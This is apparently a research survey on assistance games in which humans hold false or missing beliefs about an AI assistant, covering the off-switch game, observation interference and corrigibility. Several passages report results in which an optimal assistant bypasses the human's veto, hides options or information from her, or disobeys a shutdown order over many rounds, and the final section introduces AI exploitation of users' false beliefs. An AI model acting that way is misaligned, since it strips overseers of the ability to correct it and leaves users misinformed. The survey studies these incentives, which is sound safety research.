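Suppose a correct booking is worth 5 points and an incorrect one nothing. The user can list all her requirements, with 2 points deducted for the effort, or give only the destination and time. Both players receive the total. A full request therefore earns 3 points whatever the assistant remembers, while a short one earns 5 if the assistant remembers her other requirements and 0 if it doesn't.

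Suppose the user is unsure and thinks the assistant remembers with probability p. A short request then scores 5p points on average, so for a single journey she should send one only if p is above 3/5. Over many journeys a lower probability is enough, because one short request shows her whether the assistant remembers. Compared with writing in full, the trial loses her 3 − 5p points on average, and with probability p it gains her 2 points on every later journey. If p is 0.2, the trial is worthwhile if she has more than five journeys left after it. Over 20 journeys she can expect 65.6 points if she tries a short request on the first, compared with 60 if she always writes in full.

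A user who is sure that the assistant forgets sets p at 0, so no number of journeys makes the trial worthwhile. She earns 60 points when short requests would have earned 100. The unaware user also writes in full every time, but she hasn't assigned the memory any probability, not even 0, so she has no hypothesis to test with a short request.

The certain user and the unaware user behave alike until something prompts them. When surveyed on how likely it is that the assistant remembers, the certain user answers "zero" and carries on as before. The unaware user has to start thinking about the possibility to answer, so the question ends her unawareness. She can't get a starting probability from Bayes' rule, which only revises existing ones. The certain user can't apply the rule either if the assistant mentions an old request, because she would have to divide by the probability she gave to that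 happening, which is zero.

### What a standard game can represent

The unsure user fits a standard Bayesian game. The assistant has two possible types, in Harsanyi's sense, one with a memory and one without, and the common prior assigns probability 0.2 to the type with a memory.

A common prior can't represent a user who is wrongly certain that the assistant doesn't remember. Suppose the prior gives positive probability to a world in which she is certain of this but the assistant does remember. Her beliefs in that world are the prior conditioned on her information, which never rules out the world she is in. She must therefore give that world positive probability, which contradicts her certainty. The simplest repair is to give each player a separate prior, but then the best joint plan need not be an equilibrium.

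Separate priors still don't represent unawareness. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed that, under a few mild conditions on what unawareness means, no standard model with a single set of possible worlds can represent it. Someone who gives an event probability 0 gives probability 1 to its not happening, so the certain user believes that the assistant has no memory. The unaware user has never thought about whether the assistant has a memory, so she doesn't believe that it has one, that it doesn't, or even that one of the two must be true.

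### Letting each player have a different game

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to drop the assumption that everyone is playing the same game. In a first-level hypergame, each player has their own version of the players, actions and payoffs, and believes it is the real one. A version may contain a falsehood or lack an action. Each player solves their own version and carries out their part of the solution, and their combined actions determine the outcome. For example, in the user's version the assistant has no memory, so she does best to write in full, while in the assistant's version she knows about the memory and sends short requests. At the second level, a player has a version of the whole hypergame, so the assistant can know that she sees a different game and predict that she will write in full.

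Later theories of games with unawareness specify more precisely what each player can think about. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper replace the single set of worlds with several sets, some more detailed than others. In a less detailed set, worlds might differ in which train the assistant books but not in whether it remembers. A user who is unaware that the assistant could remember assigns probabilities only to worlds in this set, although the true world is in a more detailed one.

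Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo model games with several moves. They start with the game as an outside modeller sees it, add the games the players may think they are playing, and specify at every point which of these the player about to move thinks she is playing. In their generalised Nash equilibrium, a player has a separate strategy for each game she might think she is playing, and each strategy is a best response within that game.

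Yossi Feinberg instead specifies a game for every chain of viewpoints, such as how the assistant sees the game and how the assistant thinks the user sees it. In this model, a player can't believe that someone else has thought of a possibility that the player hasn't. For example, if the user has overlooked the assistant's memory, the assistant can know this, but the user can't wonder whether it does.

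Bai and Zhong (2026), in *Beyond Common Knowledge*, propose a simpler structure in which each player puts weights on chains of belief such as "he knows that I know", with no common prior. They wrongly argue that Harsanyi's types cannot hold beliefs about beliefs, since a type includes a belief about the other player's type, which itself includes a belief.

Their main example also shows how easily we can misjudge the position of someone with a false belief. In the Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the warlord Cao Cao sees smoke on the Huarong path, decides it is a bluff, and takes the path. Using his own probabilities, Bai and Zhong calculate that his confidence earns him 1, the highest payoff in the game. But in the novel the ambush really is on the Huarong path, so by their payoff table he loses 1. The train user who is certain would likewise report that 3 points a journey is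 the best she can get.

### How a false belief survives

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described in 1993 how a mistaken belief can last. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs about the other's strategy. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they can be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently.

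Writing in full every week is self-confirming for the certain user. She expects a correct booking and gets one. Her false belief concerns only how the assistant would respond to a short request, which she never sends. An assistant without a memory would have made the same bookings, so even a thousand journeys give her no evidence against her belief. Shared payoffs don't solve this problem. Short requests would gain both players 2 points a journey, but she alone decides what to send, and she believes a short request would lose them both 3.

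Unawareness can be less stable, because play may reveal something new. If the assistant mentions last week's booking, a user who didn't know it had a memory finds out, and is no longer playing the same game. Schipper showed in 2021 that, from any game with unawareness, some sequence of such discoveries by players who reason well leads to a game with a self-confirming equilibrium. In that equilibrium, play reveals nothing new, though the players may still be unaware of something.

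A false model can also survive despite plain evidence against it. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium (2016) is for players with misspecified models, meaning that each player considers a fixed set of models that may not include the truth. In equilibrium, each plays a best response to their beliefs, which put all their weight on the models in the set that best fit what happens in play. These models have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, where the divergence is the average of log(true probability / model's probability). The equilibrium is named partly after Robert Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose models are all wrong ends up believing the closest ones.

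Suppose the assistant remembers only the previous week's request, so a short request succeeds exactly when the user wrote in full the week before. She thinks every short request has the same unknown chance q of success. If she sends short requests in 40 percent of weeks, chosen at random, then 60 percent of them follow a full request and succeed, so the best-fitting value of q is 0.6. At that value, a short request earns 5 × 0.6 = 3 points on average, the same as a full one, and she has no reason to change. If she sent short requests more often, a smaller share of them would succeed and she would go back to writing in full.

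She earns 3 points a week, but alternating full and short requests would earn 4. Her own records contain the proof, since every failure came straight after another short request. But her model gives her no reason to look for a pattern, and the overall success rate is exactly what she expects. (Esponda and Pouzo's original definition assumes that the situation is the same every time. They extended it in 2021 to cases like this one, in which an action changes what happens later.)

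### When errors look like goals

The assistant also learns from the user's requests. Suppose again that its memory is permanent, and that it thinks she either wants it to use her past requests or would rather it didn't, perhaps for privacy. It assumes she knows that it remembers, so it expects her to send short requests 90 percent of the time if she wants it to use its memory, and to write in full 90 percent of the time if she doesn't. If it starts with a 50 percent probability that she wants it to use its memory, one full request lowers that probability to 10 percent, and three lower it to about 0.1 percent.

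The assistant has mistaken the effect of her false belief for a goal she doesn't have, and this makes the belief harder to correct. If she sends a short request in the fourth week, the probability rises only to about 1.2 percent. The assistant ignores what it remembers and gets the booking wrong, and she takes this as proof that it has no memory. If she is unaware of the memory, the assistant is wrong about which options she was choosing between, and *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* describes this kind of error.

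An assistant that allowed for mistaken users would be less confident, but it couldn't identify them just by watching, because a mistaken user who would welcome the memory and an informed user who objects to it both write in full. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result about this problem in 2018. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises it as showing that many combinations of a goal and a way of planning explain the same behaviour, and that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to find the true combination.

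One way round this is to watch the person first on tasks whose goal is known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this for people who are wrong about the dynamics, the rules by which actions change the world. They assume that in a situation s a person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = the average of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), with the next situation s′ drawn from T.

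R is her reward, V(s′) is the value she expects from s′ onwards, and T contains the probabilities she assigns to each next situation. Most earlier methods assume that T is the real dynamics and solve for R. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with a known R and find the T that makes their actions most probable. They then use that T to infer R on new tasks.

A single known task would not be enough, because a T in which every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything the person did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or allow T to include only situations that the person could really reach with one action. In a simulated grid, this two-step method recovered the goals of misguided users accurately. A method that assumed the users' beliefs were correct did not, and one that estimated beliefs and goals at the same time did better than chance but much worse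 than the two-step method.

They also tested it on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. People often crashed, and their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. The assistant worked out where each player expected an action to lead, then took the action that would really lead there. With its help, players made successful landings significantly more often. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

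But the assistant did not correct their beliefs. Their agreement with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" rose from 4.58 to 6.00, but the assistant was making the game behave more as they expected. This kind of help removes the evidence that would show a player she is wrong about the game, which matters if she later has to play without the assistant.

*Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning a direct mapping from behaviour to goals, using tasks whose goals are known, instead of modelling the person explicitly. With or without such a model, the designer has to decide in advance what the person might be wrong about. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a system to infer what simulated agents want and believe from how they move. The agents can want six kinds of activity and hold beliefs about which of 24 places are available, and the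 simulator supplies the correct answers during training. Such a system could detect that someone wrongly thinks a café is closed, but not that she has misunderstood something outside those lists.

The same problem arises if people rate an AI's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models a rating as a sum over features of the behaviour. Each term multiplies how strongly the person believes a feature is present by how much she values it. An assistant that knows her beliefs can then work out her values, as long as those beliefs vary enough. In one early experiment, people watching a video gave positive feedback to a robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. An assistant that knew they believed the hand was grasping the ball would learn that they value grasping, not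 holding a hand in front of a ball.

The formula also shows why unawareness is harder to handle than error. If a person never believes that a feature is present, its term is always zero, so we can't learn from her ratings how she would value it. Someone who has never thought about the assistant's memory could rate its bookings for years without revealing whether she would object to the memory. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they acknowledge that nobody has a full list of the features people use. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might provide a substitute.

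### How much a small mistake matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong goal. Hong and colleagues extend their limit on inference errors to people with false beliefs about the dynamics. The limit is proportional to the gap between the probabilities the person gives to each next situation and those the assistant thinks she gives. It also grows with the number of actions, and steeply with how far ahead she plans. They also trained a model to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander. As the assistant's model of the player approached this imitation, the inferred goal became steadily more accurate.

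*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It measures the distance between two goals from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. If the assistant is even slightly wrong about the dynamics the person plans with, it cannot be guaranteed to infer the person's goal with an error below 0.5.

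For example, suppose a person can choose whether to toss a coin that she believes is fair. Tossing it is worth nothing to her on average whether she values heads at 100 and tails at −100 or the reverse, so she behaves the same way in both cases. But if the coin actually lands heads 51 percent of the time, tossing it is worth 2 points on average when she prefers heads and −2 when she prefers tails. The two goals are at distance 1, so any goal the assistant infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

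Hong and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that only one goal fits the data best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring errors by the squared distance between goals. Multiplying every reward by a hundred moves a goal far from the original by that measure but leads to the same behaviour. By the same measure, a goal with tiny rewards is very close to its exact opposite.

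These are good objections, but Skalse and Abate's theorem is a worst-case result that allows every possible reward function. An assistant that knows the target is one of two block shapes may never have to tell apart a pair like the one in the coin example. Seeing the person in other situations also helps. If she believes that another coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, she will toss it only if she prefers heads. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a general proof that a goal inferred from observing someone in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can work in new environments, even if other goals also fit the observations.

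*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reassuring result for a different kind of error, where the person demonstrating a task is slightly mistaken about its objective or acts more randomly than the learner assumes. With enough data, the learner infers a goal that works in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does, provided that a goal close to the true one explains her actions. The train user who writes in full doesn't meet this condition, because if the assistant assumes that she knows about its memory, the goal that best explains her requests is the opposite of her own.

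### A human who doesn't yet know what she wants

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a human who is still finding out what she likes. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the human suggests an option each round, the robot decides which one they get, and only the human sees the reward.

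Suppose a familiar option always gives 0.5 points, and a new one gives 1 point with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The human tries the new one first, and from then on suggests whichever has done better on average. One time in five, the new option gives nothing on the first try, and she goes back to suggesting the familiar one. A robot that assumes she knows what she likes will choose whatever she has suggested most often, with ties going to her latest suggestion. If the first try fails, they therefore choose the familiar option forever and get an average of 0.3 points a round less than the new one would give.

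Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that treats a learner as an expert can fail in this way. They also prove that a robot can avoid this failure by occasionally trying every option, whatever the learner suggests, and doing so less often over time. The average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, as long as she most often suggests the option with the best average so far.

They tested several simulated learners over 50 rounds with four options, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot raised or lowered total reward compared with the human choosing alone.

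| How the human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows | Robot assumes she usually picks the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours options that could still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
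| Follows a nearly optimal rule | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

A robot that assumed the human already knew what she liked did more harm than good with four of the five learners. A robot that recognises she is learning can also do harm. The learner in the first row lost 2.18 points when paired with a robot trained for the learner in the third row. The learner who switches after every loss gained the most from a robot with the right model. Her method is poor if she uses it alone, but the robot can infer from each of her suggestions whether the last option produced a reward.

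These learners are simple algorithms, and real people may not learn like any of them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes weaker assumptions about how the human learns, and tries to recover her preferences as well as assist her.

In the bandit, each option has a true value that experience gradually reveals, but people's values can be less settled. Suppose the train user tells the assistant that she always wants the cheapest ticket, and confirms this when it checks. If the assistant assumes that she knows her own goal, it has nothing more to ask, and it will book a train at four in the morning to save a small amount. But her answer summarised how she feels about ordinary journeys, and she had never considered such an early train. An assistant that treated her answer as a summary would ask about cases where price conflicts with other things she might care about.

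*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether the human has a utility function at all. If some values cannot be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, a person may not have one. The assistant doesn't know which utility function she has, but its model rules out her having none. If she has none, the model is misspecified, and observing her for longer won't correct it.

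### Training an assistant on eight models of the human

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared eight models of the human in a much larger assistance game. They built the game to work with Minecraft, and in it an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Two models were trained only to earn reward, with the standard learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of five people building alone, with a human assistant, or both. The other three, called piKL models, each combined one of these imitation models with planning.

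The table covers the two reward-only models and the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings. Prediction error is each model's cross-entropy on the actions of real people building alone, and lower is better.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
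| Real participants | – | 80% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall. Those trained with the reward-only models did worst, because they had worked only with nearly perfect builders and were poorly prepared for others. The imitation model predicted people slightly better than the piKL model but was less useful for training, probably because its small errors accumulate and it builds much more slowly than people do.

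They chose the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table for a study with 16 people. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with it than without help. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate one. Nobody told the participants anything about the assistants, not even that they differed. Participants were particularly impressed by how the piKL assistant learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others.

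An assistant can therefore help people who don't know how it interprets them, at least in a task where they can see and undo each mistake. The ranking of the eight models is less certain because it comes entirely from simulated partners. None of the models explicitly represents what the human believes about the assistant. They can reflect false beliefs only if those beliefs affected the 18 recorded building sessions. In half of those sessions the builder worked alone, and in the rest the assistant was an experienced human player, so the recordings can't show mistakes that people make only about an AI.

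## When the assistant knows things the human cannot see

In the block game, both players could see the blocks, and the human's only disadvantage was that she might not know how the assistant would interpret her move. An assistant may also see parts of the world that she can't, such as whether a piece of code will run on her computer. What she learns about those parts then depends on the assistant's behaviour, which she can interpret correctly only if she knows its policy.

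### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether an assistant would let a human switch it off. The assistant has one possible action, worth U to both players. U may be negative, and only the human knows its value. The assistant can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

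Suppose the assistant thinks U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth 4 on average. If it waits, the human allows the action exactly when U is 10, so waiting is worth 8. In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ),

which here is the smaller of 8 and 4. This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the assistant thinks U could have either sign. It exists because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning operated the switch, waiting would have no advantage.

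The gain from waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, whatever U is, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 1/3. If the assistant is 99 percent sure that U is 10, the limit on e falls to about 2 percent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A designer could make the assistant less certain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more readily, but it would be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

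In this game, the human has to know a lot about the action but very little about the assistant. She knows U, which depends on both her preferences and the action's actual effects. She also knows what the assistant is proposing and that it will keep its word. She doesn't need to know what it believes, because she moves last and only has to compare U with 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly that chance picks U from a distribution both players know. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the human first send information about her preferences, and show that she has no reason to lie.

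### When neither player sees everything

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows U. The state of the world is random, and each player receives a private signal about it. The moves are the same as before. The players share a payoff that depends on whether the action happens and can also depend on the state. The human is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty, and the structure of the game is common knowledge.

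In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has either legacy code, made for 1.0, or modern code, made for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
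|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Over the four combinations they earn an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

With legacy code, however, the human's answer is always wrong, because she refuses on the version where it works and agrees on the version where it doesn't. She and the assistant do better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. They then earn (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 on average, more than with any other pair of policies. So the best assistant for a perfectly rational human bypasses her off switch half the time.

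The human is better off as a result, at least by the measure in the table. Garber and colleagues still see a reason for concern, because a payoff function may leave out some of what a real person cares about. An assistant that maximises that function could avoid her veto in cases where she would want to use it.

This can happen only if each player knows something the other doesn't. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, it can always ask her without lowering the payoff, even if there are facts that neither of them knows. If the assistant knows everything she knows, it never needs to ask. In the file example, either player could fix the problem by telling the other what he, she or it sees, and they would then earn 2. (Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model a better-informed assistant that can refuse orders, as a guide dog does, but its payoff differs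 from the human's.)

### More information can mean less deference

Because the players share a payoff, giving either one better information can't lower the payoff of the best pair of policies. But it can make the assistant ask the human less often. Garber and colleagues show this with an example that has three versions of the operating system and two new types of code.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
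|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the human can see only whether her version starts with 1 or 2. The best assistant always asks before running code, she agrees only on version 2.0, and they earn 1 on average. If she can see the full version number, her best policy is to agree on 1.1 as well, which is right for type B code. But with type A code, she would now refuse on 1.0, where running it helps, and agree on 1.1, where running it does harm. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking. They earn 4/3 on average instead of 1, but the assistant asks only half as often.

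Making the assistant less informed can also make it ask less. In another example, the assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code without knowing whether she is a novice or an expert. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks her when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

Letting the assistant communicate can also make it ask either more or less often. In one game, the assistant makes one of three observations, two of which are rare. If it can't send messages, the best assistant always asks, and the pair earns 7.5. If it can choose between two messages, it asks only after a rare observation and uses the message to say which one it made. The pair then earns 9.75. With three messages it can report everything it sees, so it can go back to always asking, and the pair earns 10.25. The rare observations can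 be as rare as we like, so a little communication can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does. A developer therefore can't assume that a channel for explanations will make an assistant more deferential.

### What a question tells the human

A human who knows the assistant's policy learns something when it asks her a question. In the first file example, she can infer that the code must be modern, but she would give the same answers without that inference. Garber and colleagues also give a table of payoffs in which such an inference changes her answer. The table comes without a story, so suppose the assistant may install an update on one of three machines. The human sees which machine it is, and the assistant sees whether the update is edition A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, and not installing is worth 0.

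| | Edition A | Edition B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Machine 3 | −4 | −4 |

The best assistant asks about edition A and silently discards edition B. A human who knows this agrees for machines 1 and 2, and the pair earns (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

Suppose she doesn't know the policy and infers nothing from the question. She calculates that the update is worth (2 − 3)/2 = −1/2 for machine 2, so she refuses it there and agrees only for machine 1. The assistant assumes that she understands its question, so it still discards edition B, and they earn just 1/6. If it had known how she would respond, it would have asked about both editions, and they would have earned 1/3.

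The opposite mistake also reduces their payoff to 1/6. If the assistant asks about both editions but the human thinks it has already discarded edition B, she approves the harmful update for machine 2.

| | Assistant asks only about edition A | Assistant asks about both |
|---|---|---|
| Human takes the question to mean "edition A" | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Human reads nothing into the question | 1/6 | 1/3 |

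Both matched pairs are equilibria, so a user can't tell from the rules which kind of assistant she has. As with the train bookings, being unsure does less harm than being wrongly certain. She should approve the update for machine 2 if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the assistant discards edition B. The assistant should discard it if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that she will approve. If each thinks that chance is 1/2, she approves and the assistant discards, so they both follow the better policy and earn 1/2.

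Garber and colleagues consider a human who takes the assistant's question at face value more realistic than one who plays the optimal policy. They cite experiments on other games in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only one or two steps ahead. The optimal pair of policies is also hard to compute, as in most assistance games, while the human can quickly work out a face-value answer.

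The assistant can also earn 1/2 with this human by showing her less. If she can see only whether the machine is number 3, she can't tell machines 1 and 2 apart. She calculates that installing on one of them is worth (1 + 1 + 2 − 3)/4 = 1/4 on average, so she agrees. The assistant again asks only about edition A, and they earn 1/2. An assistant that controlled what she saw would therefore have a reason to hide the machine's number from her, even though it wants exactly what she does.

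### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study this kind of hiding in general in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given her more information. One signal is more informative than another if she could turn the first into the second by adding noise, but not the reverse.

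In one of their examples, a human asks her computer which versions of a software package she can install. She doesn't know which versions work with her other software. The assistant does, but it can influence her only by removing entries from the list. If four versions are available and two would work, she picks a working one half the time from the full list, and every time if the assistant removes the other two. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant therefore hides entries, even though the human is also playing optimally.

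This seems to contradict a standard result that more information never hurts a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the contradiction by considering the assistant's whole policy. A shortened list is just worse for someone who doesn't know the policy, but someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work can tell which ones will. They prove that some optimal pair of policies involves no interference when the whole policy is considered. The assistant also doesn't need to hide individual observations if it has nothing private to convey or can send messages freely. They caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

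More generally, a human who knows the rules and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even if the assistant hides things, so that what she considers 70 percent likely is true 70 percent of the time. This is why Emmons and colleagues speak of interference rather than deception. She doesn't have to be certain of the policy, as long as the probabilities she gives to the possible policies are calibrated too.

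Another of their examples shows what happens if they aren't. An assistant tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Suppose, in a variation on their example, that the assistant reports only failures. If she knows this, she takes silence to mean success, and they earn 0.5 on average. If she thinks it never reports anything, she learns nothing from silence and doesn't run the experiment, so they earn 0. They do worst when the assistant never reports anything but she thinks it would report a failure. She then runs the experiment every time, and they lose 0.5 on average.

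### Hiding things to learn what she wants

An assistant may also interfere because it can't learn enough from the human's honest choices. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, the human is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about the brand of CPU. Both computers on offer are CPU machines of different brands, and getting her preferred brand is worth 1. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and the right choice is worth 10.

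Suppose all her possible preferences are equally likely. If she sees the real options, she picks her favourite brand, but the assistant learns nothing about her GPU preference and has to guess it later. They earn 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If the assistant makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, her choice reveals her GPU preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but they earn 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 on average.

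She could make the trick unnecessary by using a code, such as picking the first computer if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. They also earn 10.5 this way, so the assistant has no incentive to interfere if she plays optimally. But she and the assistant would need to share the code, and Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to give up the option they like better to send a signal. If she can state her preference, they earn 11 and the assistant has no reason to disguise anything. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited communication in both directions, she can take what she sees at face value and choose what she likes best, and there is an optimal strategy in which the assistant hides nothing from her.

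### Hiding things to prevent mistakes

If the human makes random errors, the assistant can have a reason to hide information even when neither player has private information. Suppose the human must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so she values that setting at its average, 4.

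Emmons and colleagues assume she is noisily rational, which means she makes more mistakes when less is at stake. With β = 1, she chooses correctly 73 percent of the time if the difference in payoff is 1, 98 percent if it is 4 and 99.9 percent if it is 7. The average payoff is then 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant shows her the summary. A channel for stating preferences wouldn't change this, because she has no private preferences to state.

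This example is weaker evidence than the others. The stated reason for the result is that people can misread a long manual, but the formula does not include length or difficulty. The summary does better only because the model assumes that someone who has just read which setting is better will choose the other one 27 percent of the time if the difference is small. The result also reverses if the human is very erratic. When β is 0.1, the manual earns about 2.60 and the summary about 2.39.

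To see how these incentives combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first quality, and the assistant sees the second quality of some products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, those with the lowest expected second quality. The human then chooses among the rest, usually favouring those with a higher first quality. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

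When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her, even though it could see the second quality of only two. When she was more reliable, hiding a product still conveyed what the assistant knew, but it also removed an option she might have had good reason to choose. Hiding helped more when the assistant could see more, and it only did harm when the assistant could see nothing.

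If she always picks the best product she can see and the assistant can see all five second qualities, hiding nothing yields 1.33 on average, hiding two or three products yields 1.42, and hiding four yields 1.33 again. In this model, the human can't object to a shorter list or ask what is missing, so the figures measure the assistant's incentive but not how people would react.

### Is the case for deference fragile?

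*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 essay by Freedman and Gleave, revisits the original off-switch game, in which the human knows the value of the action. It calls an assistant corrigible if it gives her the chance to switch it off, and argues that this behaviour depends on three assumptions: the game lasts one round, she makes no mistakes, and asking her carries no penalty.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The assistant correctly concludes that the first action is harmful. But the second may be useful and 99 rounds remain, so it disobeys the order and proposes the second. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this problem. She can then reject one proposal without ending the game, and the assistant has no reason to disobey an order to shut down.

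Over many rounds, the assistant may propose long plans that are hard for the human to judge. If it knows that she sometimes rejects good plans by mistake, it may earn more points by overruling her. It could ask about one small step at a time, but the effort of answering adds up. In the example at the start of this section, asking gained 4 points when the assistant was 80 percent sure that the action was good, and only 0.2 when it was 99 percent sure. If answering each question takes effort worth half a point, the assistant should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second.

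The essay concludes that proofs about corrigibility may not carry over to real systems. But it also points out that its incorrigible assistants usually pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected, so the failure may be mild.

In the strongest reply, a commenter on the essay argued that the crucial assumption is that the assistant has a correct model of how the human's actions depend on her goals, and a prior that doesn't exclude her true goal, not that she is rational. The simulations in *Human irrationality* also suggest this. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly requires the assistant to have well-founded uncertainty about its objective and a correct model of humans. The commenter also doubted that small steps are safe to approve, since someone asked to approve each bit that an AI sends over the internet would have no idea what the bits would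 do. One of the essay's authors agreed that a wrong model of the human is a severe problem, but thought it impossible to eliminate every error and preferred to look for methods that tolerate errors.

The update example supports the commenter's diagnosis but shows that a correct model of the human is harder to obtain than the reply suggests, because it must include her model of the assistant. The human made no mistakes, and the assistant knew exactly what each outcome was worth to her. They still earned a third of what they could have, because the assistant was wrong about what she thought its question meant.

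## When a false belief about the AI can be exploited

Neither player gained from the misunderstanding in the update example, but an AI whose objective differs from the user's might gain from one. A user's false belief about an AI is an exploitable misunderstanding if it lets the AI take an action that is better for the AI's actual objective, and worse for the user, than what would happen if she believed the truth.

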